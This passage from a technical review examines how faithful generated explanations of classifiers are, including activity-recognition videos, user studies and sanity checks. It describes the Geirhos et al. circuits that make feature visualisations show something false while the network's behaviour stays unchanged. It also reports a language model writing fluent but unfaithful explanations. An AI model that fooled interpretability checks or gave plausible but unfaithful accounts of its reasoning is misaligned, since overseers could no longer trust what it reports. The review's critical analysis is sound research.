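Different choices of the loss $L$ can be used to investigate different questions about a classifier. With $L = -h(x)$, the search becomes activation maximisation. Classifier guidance uses the classifier to adjust each denoising step, whereas DiG-IN runs the whole denoising process, evaluates the finished image and backpropagates through the process to improve the inputs.

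To compare two classifiers $f$ and $g$, DiG-IN maximises $p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$, which produces an image that $f$ confidently assigns to class $y$ and $g$ does not. In one comparison, $f$ was a version of CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. In the generated images, CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", a stone bridge as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then searched a large collection for real images of the same kinds, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. The real images provide most of the evidence for these mistakes, but it would have been hard to know what to search for without the generated ones.

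DiG-IN can find such a failure only if Stable Diffusion can draw it. Stable Diffusion also shapes the counterfactual images before the classifier has any influence. DiG-IN first changes the class name in a caption of the original photograph, for example from "dog" to "cat", and then uses Stable Diffusion to redraw the picture.

*Diffexplainer* (2024) also applies diffusion models to global explanations, which concern a classifier's general behaviour rather than a single decision.

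### Why a clearer picture can be harder to interpret

Bayes' rule separates the two influences on a reconstruction:

$$p(x \mid \Phi_0) \propto p(\Phi_0 \mid x)\,p(x).$$

The network under study determines $p(\Phi_0 \mid x)$, and the prior supplies $p(x)$. Replacing a simple regulariser with a diffusion model improves only $p(x)$. This adds detail to the picture without adding information to the embedding.

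Suppose an embedding indicates that an image contains a door but leaves the door equally likely to be black or white. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder would ideally draw the average, a grey door. The grey is wrong, but in a blurry picture it hints that the colour is uncertain. A diffusion decoder would draw a crisp black or white door, and a viewer would naturally assume that the network had encoded the colour.

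Generating many pictures from the same embedding would expose this uncertainty, but a detail that appears in all of them may not come from the embedding. If the decoder has learned that grass is green, it will produce green grass every time, even from a greyscale descriptor. Testing whether the embedding carries the colour would require giving the network photographs of blue grass and checking whether the reconstructions turned blue, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with the apple.

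### Information that the decision doesn't use

Even a perfect reconstruction shows only what an embedding retains. In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi distinguished their question, what information a network's output preserves, from the question of how the network obtained it.

The smallest possible example has an embedding of two numbers, $z = (a, b)$. Let $a$ be the tilt of the man's wrist and $b$ the vigour of his steps, both between 0 and 1. The classifier computes

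$$s = 4a + 0b - 1$$

and outputs "ascending stairs" when $s$ is positive. On the staircase, the man has $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, so $s = 1.4$. A perfect decoder recovers both numbers and draws a skeleton with a tilted wrist and high knees. If $b$ falls to 0, the knees stop moving but $s$ is still 1.4. If $a$ falls to 0.1, the skeleton looks much the same apart from its hand, but $s$ is now $-0.6$ and the label changes. The reconstruction shows $b$ perfectly, although $b$ played no part in the decision.

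An imperfect decoder can make the problem worse by leaving out $a$. Suppose the wrist's tilt moves one joint of the skeleton by 1 cm, while the vigour of the steps moves another by 20 cm. Ignoring the tilt adds 1 to the squared error, and ignoring the steps adds 400. A decoder with limited capacity will learn the steps first because reproducing them reduces its training error more, whether or not the classifier uses them.

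Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images from AlexNet's 1,000 class scores, then set the five highest scores to zero and reconstructed the images again. The quality of the reconstructions depended mostly on the other 995 scores. But the label is the class with the highest score, so those 995 could vary considerably without changing it, as long as they stayed below the highest.

### Classifying activities from average posture

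Farahmandi and Blohm (2026), in *Classifying Daily Activities Needs Posture, Reconstructing Them Needs Motion*, compared the information needed to identify an activity with the information needed to reproduce it. They used videos of 77 people performing 16 activities, including walking, crawling, kicking and sitting cross-legged. Software estimated the 3D positions of 16 joints, giving 48 numbers per frame. The researchers marked one complete movement in each recording by eye, which produced 1,385 clips.

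They summarised each clip in three ways. Temporal movement primitives describe every coordinate as a weighted sum of five smooth curves that all the clips share. Legendre polynomials describe a coordinate by its average, trend, curvature and so on, but classification worked best with the average alone, so this summary reduces each clip to a single static posture. An autoencoder compressed each clip into 32 numbers. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classified the clips from each summary.

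| Summary | Numbers per clip | Accuracy | Variation over time recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement primitives | 240 | 96.8% | about 15% to 95%, depending on the activity |
| Average posture | 48 | 96.7% | none |
| Autoencoder | 32 | 89.3% | none |

The average posture identified the activity as well as the full description of the movement did. When Farahmandi and Blohm subtracted the average posture from each clip, accuracy dropped substantially, and adding more detail about the movement did not make up the loss. They report 45% accuracy for the simplest version of this test, which describes each coordinate by its average. That figure is puzzling because each average should be exactly zero after the subtraction. The classifier may have been picking up rounding errors.

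The other half of the title follows partly from the method's design. An average posture contains no movement, and the autoencoder's decoder gives the same output for every frame, so neither could have reproduced movement, regardless of training. Farahmandi and Blohm acknowledge both limits.

Their analysis of the movement primitives is more informative. It took 69 independent directions to account for 90% of the variation in the 240 weights, but only 7 for 90% of the variation between activities. Most of what the weights retain therefore helps little in telling the activities apart, but a decoder could still turn it into a lifelike skeleton.

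The study shows that posture is sufficient for this task, but not that any particular classifier relies on it. The random forest that received all 240 weights could also have used movement. The choice of activities also favours posture, as Farahmandi and Blohm point out, since people can tell crawling from kicking without seeing movement. Walking and climbing stairs differ less in posture. The classifier in the carer's case receives accelerations from one wrist, which reveal the tilt of the wrist but not the posture of the body.

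### Circuits that fake a visualisation

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could change the pictures that activation maximisation produces without changing how the network behaves on photographs. They started with two units in the image classifier Inception-V1, one that responds to feathers ($F$) and one that responds to doughnuts ($D$). They then built a new unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut.

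The trick relies on a small extra classifier, $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture made by activation maximisation. With a large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

Suppose $k = 1{,}000$ and a photograph of a feather gives $F = 12$ and $D = 1$. Since $E = 1$ for the photograph, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 12, so $A$ responds exactly as the feather unit does. During activation maximisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$, and the search moves towards an image of a doughnut.

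The artificial pictures are easy to detect because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. The extra classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues swapped all the visualisations around by repeating the circuit for every unit in the last layer. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa with a small modification. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

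Another method, from Geirhos and colleagues, needs no extra classifier. Visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they added units with a threshold just above the level that photographs reach. These units stay inactive on photographs but control the result of activation maximisation. In a layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, all 512 visualisations became nearly identical while accuracy did not change. On 10,000 photographs from a newer test set, the altered network gave the same label as the original every time.

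### A check on an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues also tested the ordinary Inception-V1, since most developers don't sabotage their own networks. They reasoned that if a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the preceding layers as a photograph of a cat does. They compared activations layer by layer using rank correlation and rescaled the result. A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of a different class do.

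The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. So in many layers, a cat visualisation was no closer to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza would be. Unfamiliar input alone did not seem to explain this, because photographs from a dataset with none of the network's classes still resembled others of the same class much more than the visualisations resembled photographs.

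The comparison covered ten classes and one network, and its visualisations came from a method with hand-designed constraints rather than a learned generator. Images from DiG-IN look far more like photographs and might do better. Researchers could test this by running the same check on them.

### What a function's maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better images would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose activation maximisation works perfectly and reveals the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest responses, along with both values. Could a viewer then predict the unit's response $f(x)$ to another input?

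Guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range, $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. The first theorem shows that no rule for predicting $f(x)$ from the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error if the viewer otherwise knows only that $f$ is a neural network. For any rule and any $f$, there is another network with the same visualisations for which the rule is wrong by at least half that network's range. A further theorem shows that no rule can even guarantee a correct answer about whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the kinds of function considered, exact prediction is possible only for constants and for straight lines with a single input.

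Two inputs are enough to see why. Let $x_1$ be the tilt of the man's wrist and $x_2$ the stillness of his body, both between 0 and 1, and compare a unit that uses only the tilt with one that uses only the stillness:

$$f_1(x) = x_1, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - x_2.$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ reach their maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$, where the wrist is tilted and the body is moving, and their minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$. A picture of a man climbing with a tilted wrist is a correct visualisation of either function. But when he sits down and rests his tilted hand on the arm of a chair, the input is $(1, 1)$, so $f_1$ gives 1 and $f_2$ gives 0.

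$f_1$ is also at its maximum when the man sits. A realistic prior may well favour the climb over sitting, if tilted wrists and climbing appeared together in its training data.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but a viewer may still guess correctly about the units that training produces, and in some experiments people do better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm hypotheses about it.

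### Implications for activity decoders

Faking a video of a recognised activity would be easier than faking a feature visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues had to hide a circuit inside the network to fake feature visualisations. A company could fake the video by replacing the decoder in GeXSe or SEZ-HARN with one that always shows a textbook example of climbing, since neither decoder affects the label.

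The poor result on the unmodified network doesn't directly apply to activity decoders, because it concerns images that a search created from noise. An activity decoder starts from the embedding of a real recording, which the classifier processes in the normal way. The theorems also don't show that such decoders must fail. They assume that a viewer sees only a function's extremes, but a decoder can produce a video for any recording, so a researcher can compare as many as she likes.

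Geirhos and colleagues admit a limitation of their check that is more relevant to the carer. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a unit may respond only to the grass while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The check would miss this, because the network would process that picture much like a photograph. A climbing skeleton could hide a reliance on the wrist in the same way.

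## What people understand from generated explanations

A climbing skeleton can hide the classifier's reliance on the wrist. Whether this would mislead the carer depends on what she concludes from the skeleton. Only experiments with people can establish that, and most existing experiments measure something easier.

### Four things a study can measure

To measure preference, researchers can ask people whether they like a generated explanation or find it clear. To measure reading, they can ask what the explanation shows, such as a man climbing stairs. To measure prediction, they can give people new inputs and ask what the classifier will output. To measure error detection, they can include wrong labels and check whether people reject them.

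Only prediction and error-detection tasks test whether people understand the classifier. A researcher could run a preference survey or a reading test on a film clip, with no classifier involved. In a prediction task, the right answer depends on what the classifier does. If the carer has learned that the classifier relies on the tilt of the wrist, she will correctly predict "ascending stairs" for a man who sits with his hand on the arm of a chair. If she instead believes an explanatory video of lifting knees, she will wrongly predict "sitting".

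Both tests need a comparison group that sees no explanation. People can often predict a classifier's output by working out the correct answer themselves, since a good classifier usually gives it. Similarly, a carer who knows that the man is asleep in bed will reject the label "ascending stairs" with or without a video.

### Preference for GeXSe's videos

Sun and colleagues split 60 people into two groups of 30 and gave each group a different survey, in person and online. They collected about 900 valid responses.

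One group saw activities represented by GeXSe, Grad-CAM and LIME, and rated how distinguishable and interpretable the activities were on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". GeXSe had the highest median rating, but ratings of GeXSe and Grad-CAM varied more than those of LIME. Sun and colleagues present the ratings as box plots and report no statistical test.

This survey measured preference, and its question favoured GeXSe. Grad-CAM and LIME mark the readings that influenced the output; they don't depict the activity. A video of someone vacuuming represents vacuuming more clearly than bright patches on a grid, but so would a stock video chosen by label alone. If respondents had been asked which sensor mattered most, they might have preferred the heatmaps.

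The other group watched GeXSe videos made with different levels of acceleration, heart rate and temperature next to a baseline video, and rated whether they could see the changes. The median rating was highest for UCI-HAR, where only the playback speed varies, and nearly as high for Opportunity. Ratings were more divided for PAMAP2, whose videos also have the pulsing heart and the temperature bar.

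This comes closer to testing whether viewers can read the videos, but it relies on their own reports, since nobody had to say which of two videos showed the higher heart rate.

Sun and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract that the human evaluation confirms better understanding and trust than sensor outputs alone provide. Neither survey tested whether viewers understood the classifier, and the paper does not describe either one as asking about trust.

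Sun and colleagues relied on surveys because, they argue, conventional techniques for assessing interpretability do not apply to a multimodal method. This is true of the usual prediction test, in which people see a new input and predict the model's output, because nobody can guess a label from 128 rows of accelerations. But some datasets, such as UTD-MHAD, include film of the people who wore the sensors, so researchers could adapt the test to a multimodal method. They could show carers the film of a new performance and ask which label the classifier gave it, then compare carers who had studied generated videos with carers who had seen only the labels.

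### Naming the activity in a skeleton video

For SEZ-HARN's user study, De Silva and colleagues randomly selected 13 PAMAP2 recordings of activities absent from training, with at least one from each of the dataset's five activity groups, and generated a skeleton video from each recording. Fifty-three volunteers watched the videos, chose the group for each one (static, walking, house chores, sports or sitting) and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The volunteers were aged 18 to 40, and most were undergraduates. Some were beginners in machine learning and others were researchers.

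The volunteers did well on every group except house chores, where most answers were wrong. Their confidence in correct answers averaged about 4 out of 5. De Silva and colleagues attribute the failure on house chores to the complexity and variety of the activities, which include ironing, vacuum cleaning and folding laundry. The stick-figure format may also have contributed, since it doesn't show the iron and someone ironing may look like someone standing and moving an arm.

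This study tested whether volunteers could identify the activity a skeleton showed. Random guessing among five groups would be right 20% of the time, so the results are reasonable evidence that most of the skeletons are intelligible. They are not evidence that the volunteers understood the classifier, because the task did not involve its labels. For example, a volunteer who saw a walking skeleton generated for "ascending stairs" and answered "walking" was correct, because the walking group included stair climbing.

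De Silva and colleagues exclude wrong answers from the average confidence they report. If people who misread the house chores also reported confidence of about 4, confidence would not distinguish those who understood the video from those who didn't.

The researchers could also have tested whether the volunteers could detect errors, by showing each video with the label SEZ-HARN predicted and asking whether the label was right. SEZ-HARN's average accuracy on unseen PAMAP2 activities was 55.2%, so several of the 13 recordings probably had wrong labels, unless the researchers selected ones that it had classified correctly.

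### Predicting a network's response from synthetic images

There are better-designed experiments on the images that activation maximisation produces, which show what makes a unit of a network respond strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether people could predict a unit's activation. In each trial, a participant studied reference images that activated one unit of Inception-V1, some strongly and others weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

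The main experiment had 10 participants. With synthetic reference images, they chose correctly in 82% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Real photographs that activated the unit strongly or weakly were meant only as a simple baseline, but with them participants chose correctly in 92% of trials. Participants were also more confident with the photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

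A second experiment, with 23 participants, reproduced the result and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. In the version most similar to the main experiment, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argue that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. They also chose test photographs from the two extremes of the unit's response to make the task as easy as possible, so the accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would achieve in practice.

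Participants can match a photograph to a set of examples without knowing which feature the unit responds to. If every example shows a dog, they can pick the photograph with a dog in it whether the unit detects eyes, fur or whole dogs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that depends on this knowledge. They took a photograph that activated a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the unit's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

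The researchers recruited 323 people online and assigned 50 to each of five conditions in the main experiment. The conditions differed in the reference images: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or none.

The table compares the accuracies of the two tasks, in percent.

| Reference images | Which photograph activates the unit more? (Borowski and colleagues) | Which covered copy activates the unit more? (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
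|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50 | 60 |
| Synthetic | 82 | 67 |
| Photographs | 92 | 66 to 67 |

In the covering task, synthetic images improved accuracy by only about seven percentage points compared with no reference images. The mixed and blurred images did no better. Participants' carelessness is unlikely to explain these results, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

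People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Two simple rules did slightly better, at 63% each: always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered, and always choosing the copy whose patch hid less contrast. A study without a comparison group that saw no reference images could have presented 67% as evidence that people understood the units, although people could get most of that advantage over guessing without an explanation.

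The tasks differ in difficulty, so the two columns of the table are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that an artefact can help people recognise which inputs a network responds to without helping them much to identify which part of the input causes the response. Similarly, after watching several generated climbs, the carer might correctly expect real climbs to get the label "ascending stairs" but not know whether the wrist or the legs produced that label.

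The success of real photographs also suggests a baseline for activity videos. If a system has film of its training participants, a program could find the recordings whose embeddings are most similar to the man's and show the corresponding clips, without generating any video. Neither Sun and colleagues nor De Silva and colleagues compared their videos with retrieved clips. Based on the evidence from image networks, generated videos might well do worse than retrieved ones.

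### What people make of altered images

Counterfactual images seem well suited to testing whether people can predict a classifier's decisions, since they show a change to the input along with the new output. But researchers have often tested whether people can understand what the images show instead. For example, StylEx, a method published in 2021, finds visual attributes that affect a classifier and alters photographs to show each one. Its user studies tested whether people could recognise those attributes.

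Recent studies have often been small or exploratory. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), researchers showed 24 people with varying expertise several kinds of explanation, including edited photographs of birds. The static version shows the smallest edit that changes the output from, say, "blue jay" to "cardinal". In the interactive version, viewers choose an attribute to change and see whether the output changes, so they can test their guesses about the classifier. However, the explanations were mock-ups, which gave the researchers control over the presentation. Reactions to mock-ups can show which format people find useful, but not whether a working system's explanations are faithful.

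*SketchXplain* (2026) generates sketches to explain image classifiers. The researchers interviewed 15 people, five of whom had a background in art or design, about explanations of 12 images. They asked open questions such as "Why do you think the model focused on this part?", which presupposes that the model did focus on that part. A participant can answer thoughtfully from the sketch and common sense, but such an interview does not check the answer against the classifier's behaviour.

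Larger samples do not solve this problem if the questions are about opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactual explanations of decisions about tabular data, such as credit applications. Each person rated 12 explanations on five qualities, including whether the explanation was satisfying and whether the model's predicted class was accurate. The accuracy ratings could help test whether people noticed errors, if some predictions were wrong and the researchers compared the ratings for right and wrong ones. Otherwise, a high accuracy rating shows only that people believed the model.

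In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes, 17 participants compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. Before each scene, the researchers reminded them that all the explanations were factually correct. This makes sense in a study of preference, because it keeps doubts about accuracy from affecting the choice of format. It also removes the carer's problem, which is that nobody can assure her that a generated video is correct.

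*VisionLogic* (2025) uses a more informative design, although its explanations identify visual concepts in a photograph rather than synthesise a new one. Participants study images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output for new images shown without either. A control group studies without the explanations. Researchers could apply this design to counterfactual images with almost no change.

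Bender and colleagues used counterfactual images to correct a classifier without involving human participants. A simulated user with perfect knowledge of the task inspected the images and proposed corrections to the training data. The researchers argue that measuring the classifier's improvement ranks useful explanations above those that a user merely expects. This is an advantage over opinion surveys. But the simulated user never misreads an image, so the improvement shows how much information the images contain, not how much of it a person would notice.

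### Wrong explanations and overtrust

If explanations help people understand a classifier, wrong explanations should make people worse at predicting its output. An experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested this with 1,150 online participants. They studied five images with a classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images. During the study phase, some participants saw explanations, some saw none, and others saw non-informative explanations, in case having anything extra to look at made people pay more attention. The researchers had deliberately biased one of the classifiers, which distinguished huskies from wolves.

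Participants were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions when given non-informative explanations than when given no explanation. The researchers conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Bender and colleagues repeat this principle from Swartout and Moore's 1993 work on expert systems, but this experiment provides evidence for it.

The explanations in this experiment were attribution maps, so the result may not fully carry over to generated videos. A video could do more harm, because a video of a man climbing stairs looks right, while an uninformative heatmap may look odd enough to make people suspicious. But people may treat an obviously synthetic stick figure as an illustration and draw few conclusions from it.

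Overtrust is a separate danger, in which an explanation makes people more willing to accept a wrong label. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a realistic artefact has this effect on users of an activity classifier. There is good reason to expect it with a label tie, because a video made from a wrong label looks like evidence for that label.

With an embedding tie, the artefact might help people detect errors, since the skeleton can disagree with the label. The alignment scores that De Silva and colleagues report for SEZ-HARN make it possible to estimate how much. On PAMAP2, the skeleton matched the label's group for 87.8% of correct labels and 73.3% of wrong ones. Suppose the carer starts out thinking that a label is as likely to be right as wrong, which is roughly true on this dataset. After seeing a matching skeleton, the probability that the label is right should be

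$$\frac{0.878}{0.878 + 0.733} \approx 0.55.$$

A match should therefore raise her confidence only from 50% to 55%. If she takes the video as confirmation and becomes 80% confident, she is trusting it far too much. A mismatch is more informative and should lower her confidence to about 31%.

The figures are better on DaLiAc, where the skeleton matched 95.8% of correct labels and 50.2% of wrong ones. From the same starting point, a match should raise her confidence to about 66%, and a mismatch should lower it to about 8%. So a skeleton may be more useful for warning her that a label is wrong than for confirming that it is right. These estimates assume that the carer judges matches as well as the program that computed the scores, and the volunteers' trouble with house chores suggests that she would not always.

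An experiment on overtrust would need both correct and wrong labels, and would have to report the two separately. Suppose that half the labels are wrong, and that without a video people accept 90% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. They make the right decision in

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 65\%$$

of cases. Now suppose that with a video they accept 95% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. They accept more labels overall, so a survey would probably record greater trust, but the share of right decisions falls to 57.5%. Adding a group that watches stock videos chosen by label would show whether the classifier's embedding contributes anything that helps people judge the label.

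Fluent writing is also a poor guide to whether a written explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had language models explain the decisions of programs that play a computer game. They measured faithfulness by deriving predictions from each explanation and checking them against what the program did. A language model that received no evidence from explanation tools scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness. When a system tested its claims on the program before presenting them, faithfulness rose to 0.46 while fluency stayed high at 0.97. The same language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the explanations, scored their fluency and derived the predictions. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how many readers would have believed the unfaithful explanations. Kim and colleagues warn that people in high-stakes settings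 may reduce their oversight when a system presents its explanations as authoritative.

### Communication as a goal of its own

A generated video can be useful even if it reveals nothing about how the system recognizes activities. Sun and colleagues point out that visual output can show posture and spatial relationships, and that people who do not share a language can understand it. It also avoids putting a camera in the home of the person being monitored. A carer who struggles to read the label might see at a glance that the system has detected someone on the stairs. She may care much more about what that person is doing than about how a neural network works, and preference surveys and comprehension tests measure the right things for this purpose. SEZ-HARN's user study is fairly strong evidence that its skeleton videos convey most groups of activities.

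But if the purpose is communication, the system must not present the artefact as the reason for its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's judge is in danger because he takes a plausible account to be the model's reasoning, and he would be in less danger if he knew that it only illustrated the prediction. In the carer's case, the system could display the label and caption the video "Illustration of the detected activity. This is not a recording and does not show how the system decided." Calling the video an explanation would encourage her to infer that the lifting knees affected the decision.

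Even an illustration can mislead people about what happened. A GeXSe video might show a man climbing steadily in a bright hallway when the real man is struggling in the dark. A plain icon of a person on stairs would convey the label without suggesting these false details. A realistic video is better than the icon only if it conveys something the icon cannot, such as a measured heart rate, and viewers can tell the measured parts from the invented ones.

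A caption may not prevent the wrong inference, because a vivid video could influence viewers more than a line of small print. Researchers could test this by showing the same videos with and without the caption, then asking viewers what the classifier would output if the man kept his wrist tilted but sat down.

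## Testing whether a generated explanation is faithful

Surveying viewers or examining a generated video more closely cannot establish that the video reflects the classifier's recognition process. When only the label ties a video to a classifier, two classifiers that work in completely different ways can receive the same video.

### Two classifiers, one video

Suppose a woman goes running with an accelerometer on her wrist and a heart-rate monitor. Two classifiers each use only one of these sensors. Classifier A outputs "running" when the average acceleration of her wrist exceeds 10 m/s², and classifier B does so when her heart rate exceeds 130 beats a minute. In one time window, her wrist averages 14 m/s² and her heart rate is 155, so both classifiers output "running".

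If one explainer serves both classifiers and draws its artefacts from $p(e \mid x, y)$, then

$$p(e \mid x, f_A(x)) = p(e \mid x, f_B(x)) = p(e \mid x, \text{running}),$$

where $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ are the two labels. Any particular video of a runner is equally probable with either classifier. By Bayes' rule, a viewer who knows the readings and the label, and who thinks it equally likely that the classifier is A or B, should still think so after watching:

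$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{p(e \mid x, \text{running})}{p(e \mid x, \text{running})} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Lowering the heart rate in the recording to 90 while leaving the wrist readings unchanged distinguishes A from B, because A still outputs "running" and B does not. The explainer will now probably make different videos for the two classifiers, but only because the labels differ, which the viewer could see without the videos. However many recordings the viewer tries, the videos show nothing about the classifier that the readings and labels don't already show.

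The argument is weaker if the decoder reads the classifier's embedding, because the two videos could differ if A's embedding contained no trace of the heart rate and B's no trace of the arm. But both networks could retain both measurements and use only one, in which case the decoder could produce the same detailed video of a runner from either embedding. A decoder trained like SEZ-HARN's, with a stranger's movement as its target, will also tend to produce a typical run from any embedding that indicates running. Decoding from the embedding therefore makes it possible for the video to distinguish A from B, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it does.

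Such experiments are not yet routine. Kundu and colleagues note that qualitative inspection remains common in evaluating explanations of activity recognition.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test in which the researcher replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, for instance one layer at a time starting from the output, and computes the explanation again. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so an explanation of its decisions ought to change. If the explanation looks much the same, it cannot depend on what the network had learned. Some popular heatmap methods failed this test.

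For the activity systems, part of the result follows from their design. Randomising GeXSe's label head would make the labels arbitrary but leave every video unchanged, because the decoder takes its input from the other head. The corresponding step in SEZ-HARN, shuffling the class vectors among the activities, would change the labels but not the embedding or the skeleton. Both explanations therefore fail the test for the last stage of recognition.

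Randomising the encoder would affect both the label and the video, and the outcome is hard to predict. Neither Sun and colleagues nor De Silva and colleagues report trying it. If SEZ-HARN's decoder still produced a tidy climb from a random embedding, that would be strong evidence that the climb comes from the generative prior.

A changed video would be weaker evidence for faithfulness than an unchanged one would be against it. A program that plays a stock video for each label would also pass, since randomising the encoder changes the label of many windows and the program would switch videos. To rule this out, researchers should compare only windows whose label stayed the same. Even then, a random embedding may be unlike anything the decoder received in training. A distorted skeleton would show that the decoder needs familiar input, but not that it normally depicts the features the classifier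 uses.

Farid and colleagues ran a similar test on DVCE. Removing the classifier under study hardly changed their example pictures, so randomising it would probably have little effect on DVCE's output either.

### Moving the joints of a skeleton

Another test changes the classifier's input but not the classifier itself. If an explanation marks the wrist as important, changing the wrist should affect the output more than changing a joint the explanation ignores. The published work on movement applies this test to attribution maps, but it also shows what a test of generated skeletons would have to get right.

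Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, studied EfficientGCN, which recognises actions from skeletons. It is a graph convolutional network, a type that treats the joints as connected points and passes information between neighbours. They ranked the joints using Grad-CAM and an older heatmap method called CAM, and as a control they also gave the joints random scores. They then displaced the $k$ highest-ranked joints and measured how much the predicted probability changed:

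$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x) - f(x') \rvert.$$

Here $x'$ is the altered skeleton, and PGI stands for the prediction gap on important features. PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, is the same measure for the remaining joints. A faithful ranking should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

The test shifted each joint in a random direction by a fixed distance, from 2.5 cm to 80 cm. The smallest distance is within the tracking error of the camera that recorded the data. For "writing", which EfficientGCN recognised in only 174 of 272 recordings, the random ranking had a higher PGI than either heatmap method at every distance except 80 cm. For "jump up", which it recognised in 275 of 276, the rankings had about the same PGI at the smallest distances, and the paper's statements about larger distances conflict.

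It would be natural to conclude that the heatmaps are worse than guesswork. However, the test may have been too weak to tell. Pellano and colleagues found that the predicted probability changed very little even when the joints moved a long way. One possible reason is that each joint received the same displacement $d$ in every frame. EfficientGCN uses velocities as well as positions, and a constant displacement disappears from a velocity:

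$$(p_{t+1} + d) - (p_t + d) = p_{t+1} - p_t.$$

If the program calculated velocities from the displaced joints, one of the network's main sources of information about movement was never disturbed.

Pellano and colleagues concluded that faithfulness, measured this way, may be unreliable for EfficientGCN. The abstract of the published version of *From Movements to Metrics* says, a little more cautiously, that the metric may not be reliable across all classes. Pellano and colleagues place more trust in stability, which means that small changes in the input change the explanation only slightly, and Kundu and colleagues endorse that preference in their review. Preferring stability would be a mistake for generated explanations, because a stock video of a runner, chosen by label alone, is perfectly stable as long as the label stays the same.

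### Why a random comparison matters

Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, criticised these displacements because PGI and PGU followed the same trend as when joints were chosen at random. They instead altered their graph networks, which have a learned weight for each joint, by reducing a joint's weight to 0.00001 to try to mask it. The masking may be incomplete, because the connections from a joint to its neighbours keep their full strength in the matrix they define.

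One of Tempel and colleagues' classifiers looks for signs of cerebral palsy in infants' movements. The data came from 557 videos, with 29 body points tracked in each. They ranked the points by SHAP and masked those that contributed most to a prediction of cerebral palsy. The table shows how this masking and random masking affected sensitivity, the percentage of true cases that the classifier finds.

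| Points masked | Chosen by SHAP | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 69.6 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 61.2 |

Masking the ten points that SHAP selected lowered sensitivity by 57 percentage points, compared with 33 for ten random points. The SHAP ranking therefore clearly contains information about the classifier, but masking random points produced more than half as large a fall. Without that comparison, a reader might have credited SHAP with the entire fall.

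The evidence is weaker for infants without cerebral palsy. The classifier correctly classified 87.3% of these infants before masking, 75.3% after Tempel and colleagues masked the ten points that SHAP linked most strongly to the absence of cerebral palsy, and 80.4% after they masked ten random points. Kundu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this study as confirming the fidelity of SHAP explanations.

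Two explanation methods can pass the same test and still disagree. A follow-up, *Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024), used the same masking to compare SHAP with Grad-CAM. On everyday actions, masking the joints that either method identified did more damage than random masking, and the paper treats this as support for both. But the two methods ranked the joints differently. At one moment in a recording of someone picking something up, SHAP emphasised the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM emphasised the left limbs.

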